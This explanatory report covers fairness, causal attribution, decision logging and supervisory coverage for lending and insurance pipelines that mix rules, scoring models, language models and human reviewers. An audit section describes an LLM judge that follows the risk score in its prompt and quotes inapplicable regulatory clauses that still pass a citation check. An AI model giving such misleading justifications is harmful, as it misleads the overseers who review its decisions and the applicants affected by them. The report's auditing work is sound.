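They illustrate the problem with ten equally able students who have all won places at a university. Two can pay their own way, five need a quarter of their tuition and three need all of it. The financial aid office has limited money, so it gives each student the same chance of a full package. This seems fair on its own, but the two students who can pay can attend in any case, while the others can attend only if they are offered aid. A mortgage applicant could face a similar problem if a bank approved loans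 fairly but also required a deposit that some equally creditworthy people did not have.

The gap between two people's chances of approval can also widen when one approval is enough, as when a bank gives refused applicants a second review. If one person has a 50 percent chance at each review and another has 1 percent, their chances over two independent reviews are 75 percent and about 2 percent, so the gap grows from 49 points to 73. Dwork and Ilvento show that the gap can't widen past the fairness limit if everyone has at least an even chance at each review.

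#### Unfair parts in a fair pipeline

Disparities at different stages can also cancel out. If group B passes the rules at 0.80 times group A's rate and passes a later stage at 1.25 times group A's rate, the two groups have equal approval rates overall. An auditor who examined either stage alone would report a disparity.

Dwork and Ilvento describe a way to produce this effect deliberately. Suppose a school's soccer team picks its players before the orchestra holds auditions, and nobody can do both. Ana and Ben are equally good musicians. Ana has a 50 percent chance of joining the soccer team, so she reaches the audition half the time, while Ben always does. If the orchestra accepted each of them 60 percent of the time, Ana's overall chance would be 30 percent and Ben's 60 percent. To correct for this, the orchestra considers Ben only half the time, which lowers his chance to 30 percent. An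 audit of the orchestra alone would find that it accepts Ana twice as often as Ben when both audition, and would wrongly flag this as unfair.

The correction works only if everyone has some chance of reaching the later stage, the orchestra knows those chances, and no other orchestra is offering places. A knockout rule breaks the first condition because an applicant it always refuses has no chance of reaching the model, and no adjustment at that stage can compensate. The method is also a poor choice for an orchestra or a bank because it equalizes chances by lowering Ben's.

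These results don't fully apply to lending. There is no agreed measure of how similar two loan applicants are, and Dwork and Ilvento assume that one exists. Most lenders also use hard limits, such as the 45 percent ceiling at Carol Dietz's bank, which violate individual fairness on their own because they treat nearly identical applicants differently. Real stages are rarely independent either, since a low income can count against someone in the rules, the score and the human review. The group arithmetic in the first table still holds despite these problems, because each later rate is calculated only from the people who reached that stage.

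### When a decision depends on other cases

All the examples so far assume that an applicant's chance at each stage doesn't depend on who else is there. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) drop this assumption and get a much worse result. They study pipelines in which one stage picks a group of people, called a cohort, and the next scores each member, possibly by comparison with the others. They call the scoring fair within a cohort if the difference between any two members' scores is no greater than the distance between those two people.

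Suppose a company divides equally qualified people into a red team and a blue team, then picks one team by coin toss. It gives every member of the chosen team the same score, which is the top score for red and zero for blue. An auditor of the selection would find that everyone had the same chance, and an auditor of the scoring would find that all members of a team got the same score. Neither audit would detect that two equally qualified people, if selected, would get scores at opposite ends of the scale depending only on their team.

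Dwork and colleagues give a more realistic example in which each team has a bonus pool of 100 to divide. Alice and Frank are equally qualified, both rated 0.8. Alice's team has another member rated 0.8 and one rated 0.7, so she gets 35. Frank's next best teammate is rated 0.6, and Frank gets 57. That teammate gets 36, more than Alice, although she is clearly better qualified. A company could exploit this by repeatedly placing minority employees on teams with slightly stronger colleagues. It could do the same harm with good intentions, for instance by placing talented minority employees together for mutual support.

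The problem disappears if the score doesn't depend on the rest of the cohort, as in much automated lending. Dietz's bank compares her 6.5 percent risk with a fixed cut-off, regardless of who else applies that day. Quotas, budgets and ranked batches bring the problem back. Suppose a bank sends borderline files to reviewers in batches of 20 and lets them approve only the best five. An applicant who would rank fourth in one batch might rank ninth in another and be refused, even if both reviewers rank their files perfectly. NaviHealth's target for nursing-home stays could have worked similarly if it covered many patients together.

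An end-to-end test could reveal such gaps if it compared similar people across batches, but comparing their average outcomes would not always be enough. Dwork and colleagues describe two equally qualified people who receive job offers that state their chance of promotion. Danielle's offer always states 70 percent, while Charlie's states 100 percent seven times out of ten and zero otherwise. Their average chances are identical, but only Charlie risks getting an offer with no prospect of promotion.

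According to Dwork and colleagues, testing the pipeline only as a whole also gives designers little guidance on any one part and ties the parts together, so a company that changes its bonus policy has to reassess its hiring. They propose designing the selection stage to stay fair under a whole family of later scoring policies. For example, if replacing one team member with a similar person never changes the scores much, some ways of choosing teams keep the whole pipeline approximately fair. This requires the designers to know in advance which scoring policies the company might use. In a bank where credit policy staff own the rules and another department sets the reviewers' quotas, someone would have to give the designers that information.

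## How to establish which component decided

An end-to-end test can show that a pipeline refuses people it should approve, but not which part is responsible. Asking a language model to read the records and identify that part works badly. Shah notes in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) that the best such method identified the decisive step only about 14 percent of the time on a benchmark of failures in multi-agent language-model systems. Changing one part and running the case again is more reliable.

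### Changing one component at a time

US courts use the same idea. In *Bostock*, a 2020 job discrimination case, the Supreme Court said that courts apply a but-for test by asking them to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*).

To apply the but-for test to a pipeline, an investigator replaces one component's output with a neutral value that the rest of the pipeline can accept, and leaves everything else alone. If the decision changes, the component was a but-for cause. For the neutral values, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, use a rule that never fires, a language model that abstains and a check that lets everything through.

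A reviewer declined Carol Dietz's loan after the language model had recommended approval. If the neutral value for the reviewer is "accept the recommendation", she gets the loan, so the reviewer was a but-for cause. Whether the scoring model was also a cause depends on its neutral value. If the bank sends files without a score to review, her file still reaches the same reviewer, who declines it. If the bank treats a missing score as low risk, it approves her automatically, and the model counts as a cause. Both choices are defensible, so investigators should fix the neutral values before they see any results, and report them.

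Human reviewers are harder to test than software because they remember cases they have already decided. The language model had flagged Dietz's dependence on one bookkeeping client, and the reviewer declined her for that reason. To learn whether the flag affected the decision, the bank would have to show the file to other reviewers, including the flag for some and omitting it for others.

The test also fails when either of two components would have produced the result on its own. If the taxi driver had an old default as well as unreadable bank statements, correcting only the look-back rule or only the income rule would not change the result, so each rule's owner could truthfully report that their rule made no difference.

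One remedy is to grade a component's responsibility by how many others would have to change before it became decisive. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* sets the degree of responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is that number. Each of the taxi driver's two rules has a responsibility of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter's responsibility is 1, according to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). These numbers don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be used to divide responsibility for a result among components.

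Changing one thing at a time can also count the same result twice. Without the old default, the taxi driver's refusal depended on both the prompt and the income rule. Changing either one would have reversed it, so each appears fully responsible.

### Shapley credit

Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems. It is the average difference a component makes over all combinations of the others. To calculate it, an investigator starts with every component at its neutral value, switches them on one by one in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. As a formula:

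φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of components, S is a set of components that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the probability of the decision when only the components in S are on. The sum runs over every such S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i.

The credits always add up to the difference between the full pipeline's output and its output with every component switched off. If either of two rules would refuse the taxi driver on its own, the one switched on first gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2 across the possible orders. If the refusal needs both the prompt and the rule, the one switched on second gets all the credit, and each again averages 1/2.

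Credit can also be negative. In a hypothetical case, a language model flags a payment as suspicious, and a later gate cancels the flag because the evidence doesn't support it.

| Order of switching on | Change made by the language model | Change made by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, then gate | +1 | −1 |
| Gate, then language model | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1/2 | −1/2 |

In the second order, turning on the gate changes nothing because there is no flag to cancel, and turning on the language model then changes nothing because the gate cancels its flag. The credits add up to zero, as they should, because the payment goes unflagged whether both components are on or both are off. Anyone who looked only at the final decision would think that neither component had done anything. But if a firm removed the gate because it never flags a payment, the language model's flags would no longer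 be cancelled.

Shapley credit does not always describe what happened in a particular case. Suppose a second rule, placed after the gate, would also have cancelled the flag. The language model's credit becomes +1/3, and the gate and the rule get −1/6 each. The rule had nothing to cancel, but it gets credit for what it would have done without the gate. Chaughule and colleagues found this pattern in eight of their tests. The per-case test is better for an applicant who disputes a refusal, because she needs to know what caused it. Shapley credit is more useful to an engineer deciding which parts to keep.

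The number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 16 for four components to about a million for twenty. For long chains, Shah estimates each component's credit from a random sample of orders of the components. In a simulated three-step pipeline where a failure happened only when two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those two steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero.

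### An audit of a cryptocurrency pipeline

In November 2026, Chaughule and colleagues applied these methods to a research pipeline that looks for criminal money in Bitcoin transactions. It makes no decisions about credit or insurance, but it combines the same kinds of parts:

1. Learned models give a risk score to each transaction and to the wallets, or accounts, linked to it.
2. One language-model agent gathers evidence, and another retrieves clauses from financial crime regulations.
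3. A language model called the judge reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and decides whether to flag the transaction.
4. A gate cancels the flag if the cited clauses don't support it.
5. A fixed override rule flags the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

The researchers used 120 cases, of which 80 were lawful transactions and 40 were hard cases linked to a wallet that had been used in crime. Only 8 of those 40 were themselves illicit. For each case, they collected the evidence once, ran the judge on it five times, and calculated the credits for the override, the judge and the gate.

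On average, the pipeline flagged a case with a probability of 0.587. This is how the credit divides.

| Cases | Override rule | Language model (judge) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The override rule accounted for about 94 percent of the total. The judge added another 20 percent, but all its flags were false alarms on lawful transactions, and the gate cancelled most of them.

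A large credit doesn't mean that a component decided well. The override fired on only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions. In a separate test on later transactions, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 lawful ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

#### The prompt that never fully arrived

In the first runs, nobody had set the maximum length of the judge's input, and the server cut off long prompts without warning. When the researchers repeated the test on the 120 cases, the judge failed to reach a verdict in 70 percent of cases with a 4,000-token limit and in none with a 32,000-token limit. An auditor who saw only the first runs could have concluded that the model was useless, although a setting outside the model had caused many of the failures.

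The short limit also changed how the credit was divided. The judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's was +0.095 instead of −0.087. The results of such an audit therefore hold only for the configuration tested.

#### The copied score

The researchers also tested whether the judge's decisions depended on the evidence or only on the transaction's risk score. They changed only the score in the prompt, from 0.10 to 0.90. The judge and three other open models flagged all 24 real Bitcoin transactions at 0.90 and none at 0.10.

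The prompt, the data and the choice of model all seem to have contributed to how closely the verdicts followed the score. The prompt instructed the models to match their verdict to a risk level based on the score, and the transaction data consisted of anonymous numbers that a reader could not interpret. With a neutral prompt, the judge's flag rate still rose by 57 percentage points with the higher score, and a much larger model from the same family still followed the score every time. The researchers also tested written cases with readable facts and a score that contradicted them. Under the original prompt, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the wrong score in 96 percent of calls, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16 percent.

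Hiding the score from the judge did not make the judge independent of it, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen the score. The researchers could often tell whether a hidden score was high or low from details such as how many wallets the agent had looked up. A lender could have the same problem if it hid the credit score from a reviewer but let software that had seen the score choose which documents the reviewer read.

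Despite this copying, changing the judge's score moved the final probability of a flag by only 0.037. The gate rejected almost all the judge's flags, and the override decided most of the remaining cases. A test of the language model alone would have revealed a serious flaw but not how little it affected the outcome.

#### Real citations that did not apply

The pipeline checked that every clause the judge quoted appeared in the retrieved regulations, but not that the clause applied to the case. To test whether this was enough, the researchers replaced the relevant clauses for written cases of money laundering with clauses about a different scheme. With the score hidden, the judge still flagged 90 percent of the cases that broke the rules. Across all the cases with the wrong clauses, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word in 50 of 123 flags, and every quotation passed the check.

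An adverse action notice could give the wrong reason in the same way if a language model cited a real section of the bank's credit policy for a refusal that a different rule had caused.

#### How far the findings reach

Chaughule and colleagues examined only this pipeline in depth, using very few illicit transactions and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also ran quick tests on two published security pipelines, replacing the developers' original models with a small one, and found that the language model's assessment had little or no influence on the final label in either. A bank or an insurer therefore can't assume that the 94 percent figure applies to its own system, but it can use the same method if it has kept the necessary records.

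### What a decision log must hold

Rule engines and learned models usually keep separate logs. Solozobov writes that in hybrid systems the two logs can have different formats and retention periods, with no shared clock to order their entries. Because different teams own the two components, the handoff between them can easily end up with no team responsible for it.

Suppose Dietz's bank lowers its decline cut-off from 10 percent to 5.8 percent at noon. The model's log shows a risk estimate of 6.5 percent at 11:59, and the loan system's log shows a refusal at 12:01. If neither log contains the cut-off, an auditor can't tell whether the new cut-off or a faulty rule caused the refusal. If the bank deletes the model's log after 90 days, the auditor also loses the estimate.

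*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 existing log formats and finds none that covers the rules, the model, the handoffs and the human decisions together. It proposes a single record for each decision. The following table combines the fields of that record with proposals from other researchers discussed below.

| Layer | What the log should hold for each case |
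|---|---|
| Input data | The values received, their source and version, and the time of retrieval |
| Rules | Every rule the software checked, its version and its result |
| Learned model | The model's version, its inputs and its score |
| Cut-offs | The values in force and the version of the policy that set them |
| Prompts and scaffold | The full text sent to the language model, its settings, each tool result and each action carried out |
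| Human review | The outcome before and after the review, and who changed it, when and why |
| Handoffs | What each component received from the others, how the software combined their outputs, and what it did if one was missing |

Handoffs between components are easy to overlook. Logging them would have revealed the taxi driver's problem at once, because the log would have shown that an unreadable document was passed on as an income of zero. For agents, the log should record the actions the software carried out, since the model's account of them can be wrong.

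*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends keeping cut-offs outside the model and recording each change to them as a new version of a written policy. Each decision's record then includes the model's probabilities, the cut-off and the final outcome. With these records, an auditor could apply an old cut-off to last month's cases and count the decisions that change, without rerunning the model.

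A firm also needs to know who approved each change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, prompt template and settings in use that day, and the approvals behind them. Many firms have this information scattered across configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes keeping it in one chronological record, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits can be detected.

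An audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. If a bank's refusals rise the day after someone edits a prompt, investigators have good reason to suspect the edit, but they would still have to rerun the refused cases with the old prompt to learn whether it was responsible.

Even a complete log doesn't show whether the inputs were correct, because it records them as the pipeline received them. Replaying a refusal based on one of Equifax's faulty scores, for example, would only have reproduced the refusal.

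### Reproducibility, storage and privacy

A complete log doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Even with randomness turned off, commercial language models can respond differently to the same prompt, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In one of the lab's experiments, 1,000 runs of a prompt produced 80 different answers (reported in Mahale, 2026, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*). Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes how calculations are rounded. The number and type of chips can also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

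Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the lab's original version. A bank that rents its language model from a vendor may not have this option, and if the vendor retires the model, the bank cannot recover it from logs.

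The alternative is to run each version many times and compare the rates. If a language model recommends approval in 96 of 100 reruns with the old prompt and 40 of 100 with the new one, the prompt clearly affects the recommendation. Mahale advises first rerunning the unchanged case to measure how much the results vary on their own, then ignoring any effect smaller than that.

Randomness in later steps can also mislead investigators. If they rerun an early step that has no connection to the outcome, and every later step makes new random choices, the decision may change anyway and the early step will look like a cause. Mahale solves this by reusing the original random choices in the later steps, which is possible only if the log recorded how the software generated them. Building in this record at the start takes almost no effort, but nobody can add it afterwards.

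That method has its own weakness, because it can miss a component that affected the outcome. Mahale demonstrates this with a simulated pipeline in which one step affects the outcome both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the two effects cancel exactly. For example, a document might add half a point to an applicant's score and also trigger a check that subtracts half a point. Removing the document would leave the score unchanged, even though the document had two effects on it.

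Some steps are unsafe to repeat. A rerun could send a second refusal letter or request a new credit report, which might contain different data. Shah avoids the problem by using simulated tools. Mahale would require firms to label each tool by whether it is safe to run again, and to save the data it read the first time. No firm has tried Mahale's full list of requirements on a live system.

Storage is a smaller obstacle for loans than for card payments. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so a million loan applications would need at most 20 gigabytes, plus space for the text sent to language models. Writing full records could be 10 to 50 times slower than writing the minimal entries used in speed tests, which matters when a payment system has only milliseconds to decide. He therefore suggests a short record of 200 to 500 bytes for routine decisions and a full record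 for risky or unusual ones.

That would save a lender space, but the short record leaves out the rules checked and the model's score, so nobody could use it to run a but-for test. A refusal under the mistyped look-back rule would also look routine. A lender could instead keep full records of every refusal and of a random sample of approvals.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with replay. A complete log contains applicants' incomes, debts and bank statements, and it can also be used to monitor staff, as Ojewale and colleagues warn. Solozobov recommends storing a digital fingerprint of sensitive values instead of the values themselves. A fingerprint can prove that a bank statement has not changed since the decision, but a language model can't read income from it, so the bank has to keep the statement to replay the case. The bank could store the statement separately under stricter access controls,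 with only a pointer in the main log. Once the bank deletes the statement, it can't rerun the steps that depended on it.

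## Which layers bank and insurance supervisors cover

A bank is more likely to log its decisions and rerun its refusals if a supervisor asks it to, and what supervisors ask for depends heavily on how they define what they cover. The main US guidance on bank models leaves out most hand-written rules and all language models. Insurance regulators generally use broader definitions, but they have little that applies directly to targets set for staff.

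### What counts as a model at a US bank

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share federal supervision of US banks. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call the new guidance SR 26-2, its Federal Reserve number. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

In the text that the Federal Reserve published, a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory and turns data into "quantitative estimates". The agencies exclude:

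- simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation
- deterministic rule-based processes and software with no such theory "underpinning their design or use"
- generative AI and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving"

To count as a model, a component must be complex, rest on theory and produce an estimate. The agencies do not define "complex". The table applies their definition of a model to the invented bank that refused Carol Dietz.

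| Part of the pipeline | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed debt payments of 2 percent of the balance | Only as an input to the score | The assumption is arithmetic, but the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk |
| Knockout rules | Usually not | They are deterministic and return "decline" or "continue" |
| Logistic regression | Yes | The guidance applies to traditional statistical models |
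| Cut-offs of 5 and 10 percent | Doubtful | They are fixed numbers, but the bank applies them to a model's estimate |
| Language model, prompt and scaffold | No | The agencies exclude generative AI |
| Human review | No | A reviewer's judgment is not a quantitative method |

The first row has an odd consequence for Dietz's bank, which uses the 2 percent assumption in both the score and its 45 percent ceiling on obligations. The guidance would give a validator reason to question the assumption as an input to the score, but the ceiling is where a slightly different assumption would have decided her case.

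#### Rules and cut-offs that come from statistics

Suppose two banks refuse applicants whose obligations exceed 45 percent of income. The first bank's credit committee copied the figure from a competitor, while the second bank's analysts studied past loans and found that defaults rose sharply above that level. The exclusion for rule-based processes plainly covers the first bank's rule, but it does not cover the second bank's rule, because statistical theory informed its design.

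The second rule still isn't a model, because it is not complex and it produces a refusal instead of an estimate. But the analysts' study might well be one. A careful bank could validate the study and leave the rule to its credit policy staff. Then nobody applying the model guidance would notice if someone had typed 54 into the table instead of 45.

Dietz's bank set its 10 percent cut-off at the break-even point. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic like this calculation, even though the reasoning behind it is economic. If the bank used another statistical model to estimate its loss on a default, the agencies do cover that model.

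A cut-off is probably best read as part of how a bank uses a model. The guidance covers model use, including misuse of a sound model. An examiner could therefore ask why the bank refuses people above 10 percent, and wouldn't first have to prove that the cut-off is itself a model. The examiner couldn't question a knockout rule that runs before the model on the same grounds, because the bank isn't using the score when it applies that rule.

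#### Whose losses count

The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models. If a bank wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy people, they may have to pay more to borrow elsewhere, while the bank loses only the profit on 200 loans. The bank may also treat a model as immaterial, depending on the model's purpose and its importance to the bank's business. The bank then needs to do little more than list the model and watch its performance. It does not have to count the people it refused when judging either a model's risk or its materiality.

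The guidance recommends that banks assess risk in aggregate, including "interactions and dependencies among models" and their reliance on the same data or assumptions. This would help a bank whose fraud score and credit score both used a faulty income field. It applies less well when a rule, a score and a document check each screen out some applicants, because only the score is clearly a model.

Under a separate section on outside suppliers, banks should try to understand a vendor's model and keep checking that it stays accurate, even if the vendor does not share its code. A lender that bought scores from Equifax would therefore have reason to monitor them, though perhaps not often enough to catch an error as brief as the one in 2022.

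### What the 2011 guidance covered

The 2011 definition of a model included mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions, and did not require complexity. It also covered methods whose inputs were partly or wholly expert judgment, as long as the output was a number. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that the old wording could be read to include a wide range of quantitative tools.

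Under the old guidance, a model had three components: one that supplied data and assumptions, one that produced estimates, and one that turned the estimates into useful business information. A supervisor could have argued that a cut-off belonged to the third component. A scorecard with hand-picked weights, like Earnest's first one, would also have easily fitted the old definition. Under the new definition, a bank could argue that adding up hand-picked points is simple arithmetic. That argument might fail, because the new guidance discusses models whose design relies heavily on expert judgment, and Earnest chose its variables on the theory that they predicted default.

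The older guidance was more specific about procedure too, as Sullivan & Cromwell describe:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of models | At least once a year | No set schedule |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates approve policies and review them yearly | Clear roles and accountability |
| Independence of validators | Specific mechanisms, such as linking pay to the quality of validation | Enough independence to stay objective |
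| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding the model, monitoring it and analyzing outcomes |

A broader definition did not guarantee better checks. Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool used the wrong fees for years while the 2011 guidance was in force, though it is unclear from public accounts whether the bank classed the tool as a model.

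The OCC also rescinded *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance that paid more attention to what people did with a score. It listed "excessive overrides" among its concerns, along with scoring characteristics that might have a disparate impact. For rules, cut-offs and overrides, losing this guidance may matter more than the narrower definition of a model. The OCC partly made up for the loss in June with its lending handbook, whose advice on decision criteria covers cut-offs and would also fit knockout rules. Examiners can therefore still ask about both, but as a matter of credit risk.

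### Who has to follow it

The guidance is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The 2011 text had no size threshold, but the FDIC added one of $1 billion when it adopted that text in 2017. Neither version would have covered Earnest, a lender that is not a bank.

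Even a large bank may depart from the guidance. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. This is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, under which supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

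In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies cite supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as their reasons, and say they want an approach tailored to each bank's size and risks. They excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. That is a stronger reason to avoid detailed technical rules than to leave out general principles, such as testing a system before use and monitoring it afterwards, which don't depend on how the technology works.

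The same bulletin promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post by the financial software foundation FINOS, took this as a sign that the exclusion was an opening for comment rather than a retreat. More than seven months later, the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that ran to December 2, included no such request.

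### Other routes to the excluded parts

Supervision still covers systems that the model guidance excludes. The agencies expect a bank to use its general risk management to decide what controls those systems need. For example, a bank that lets a language model recommend loan decisions still has to run its business safely and obey consumer law.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that supervisors had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September. These materials could matter most for the many state-supervised banks below the $30 billion threshold.

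#### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order that the OCC now uses for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. Credit decisions are the first use the OCC lists. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out.

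The OCC's most useful idea for a hybrid pipeline is that risk depends less on technical sophistication than on what a system can do, how much authority it has and how closely people watch it. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under the April guidance, by contrast, the first test is whether a method is complex enough to be covered.

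Examiners who use the framework could reach several layers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these points among others:

- **Purpose.** Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what a system is for, which data it can use, what it can do and when a person must step in.
- **Prompts.** Data governance may cover new data created through prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data that the bank supplies.
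- **Human review.** Someone who monitors a system should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.
- **Monitoring.** A bank may track average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm.

The last point could lead an examiner to cases like the taxi driver's, which a good average would hide.

Whether a prompt change is material is left to judgment. A sensible bank would decide by testing the new prompt on stored cases. If adding a sentence changes the recommendation in 30 of 1,000 cases, the change is material to at least some applicants, even if the sentence is short.

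The framework places only a weak obligation on banks. The OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework and the April guidance also leave a gap between them, because an ordinary table of knockout rules is not a model, generative AI or, in the usual sense, an agent. An examiner could cite the OCC's rules-based example to treat an engine that automatically refuses people as an agent, but that example concerns a system that starts transactions.

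#### Vendors and the safety backstop

When a vendor supplies the rules engine or the language model, examiners can also ask how the bank manages that vendor. The agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers in September and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). This oversight can cover a vendor's component whether or not it is a model, but it doesn't cover a rules table that the bank's own staff maintain.

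For everything else, much depends on the agencies' general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, and they changed their approach to it in August 2026. The OCC's revised policies focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not lead to similar action against a community bank.

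Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop policies that raise the bar for criticizing banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The concern applies to applicants refused because of a mistyped rule. Losing a few hundred good customers is unlikely to threaten a large bank's safety, so an examiner would probably need to find a violation of law, not just poor model management, to criticize the bank.

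### The UK's treatment of complex rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, defines a model in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024. The definition resembles the 2011 US one and does not require a model to be complex. It also allows a model's output to be qualitative. A language model that reads bank statements and writes "recommend approval" can therefore meet the PRA's definition, whereas the US agencies explicitly exclude it.

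The PRA also says that a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk framework to deterministic methods that are not models, such as sets of decision rules, if they are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. This wording would suit a large rules engine with hundreds of interacting conditions. The bank could keep an inventory of the rules, test changes and have someone independent review them, without treating the rules as a predictive model.

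A single bad entry might still not be covered. The rule with the mistyped look-back period is simple, though many people are refused because of it. A bank could decide that no rule was complex if it judged each one separately, but it would be more likely to include the rules engine if it judged the engine as a whole.

SS1/23 also covers some human changes to a model's output. One of its five principles concerns the adjustments banks make when a model does not capture a risk adequately, and these can include overrides. The principle is mainly a control on known weaknesses in models, so it is poorly suited to cases such as an underwriter giving one applicant a better rate because of where the applicant works.

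In Britain, the PRA's SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A lender outside that group can use a rules engine and a prompt without being subject to it.

### Insurance supervisors

Insurance supervisors mostly ask what a tool affects, where its data comes from or how an insurer reached a decision about a particular person, rather than whether the tool is complex. The table gives an interpretation of four sets of rules. "Staff targets" means targets such as the one naviHealth reportedly set for nursing-home stays.

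| Source of the rules | Hand-written rules | Cut-offs | Prompts | Staff targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commissioners' model bulletin | Probably, when software applies them | Yes, as part of a system | Yes, as part of a system | Only through general insurance law |
| Colorado | If they use outside consumer data | If they use outside consumer data | If they use outside consumer data | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes, if they set conditions for coverage | Not when they only select cases for review | Yes, if they affect coverage decisions | Only through the resulting decisions |
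| EU insurance authority's opinion | Usually not | Yes, as part of an AI system | Yes, as part of an AI system | Indirectly, through human oversight |

#### The commissioners' bulletin and its questionnaires

US states regulate most insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which a state can issue to the companies it supervises. About half the states had issued it within two years.

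The bulletin defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates predictions, recommendations, content or other output that influences decisions. A rules engine fits that definition fairly well, and so does Cigna's PxDx, if it works as reported. The US bank agencies' definition would exclude PxDx's list of code pairs as a deterministic process.

Insurers should have a written program for managing these systems, including those from vendors, throughout their use. The program should be stricter where the possible harm to consumers is greater and where people are less involved in the final decision. The bulletin creates no new legal standard but reminds insurers that existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling apply whatever tools they use. A staff target would come under those laws because it is an instruction to employees, not a system.

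In 2026 the NAIC took a more practical step, a pilot in 12 states of questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. They come in four parts:

1. how many AI systems the insurer uses, in which parts of its business, and how many affect consumers
2. how it governs them and assesses their risks
3. details of its high-risk systems
4. the kinds and sources of data that the systems use

Insurers objected that the questionnaires cover simple rule-based models. They have a point, since a company with 4,000 small rules in its claims software could spend months describing them and tell its examiner very little. But exempting all simple rules would leave out those with errors, such as a mistyped look-back period or a bad list of code pairs. It would make more sense to let insurers group routine rules and give details only for those that can refuse or reduce a claim without further review.

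Regulators also declined to exempt tools that only influence decisions. In health insurance, an exemption for tools that leave denials to a person would probably have applied to both EviCore's algorithm and nH Predict.

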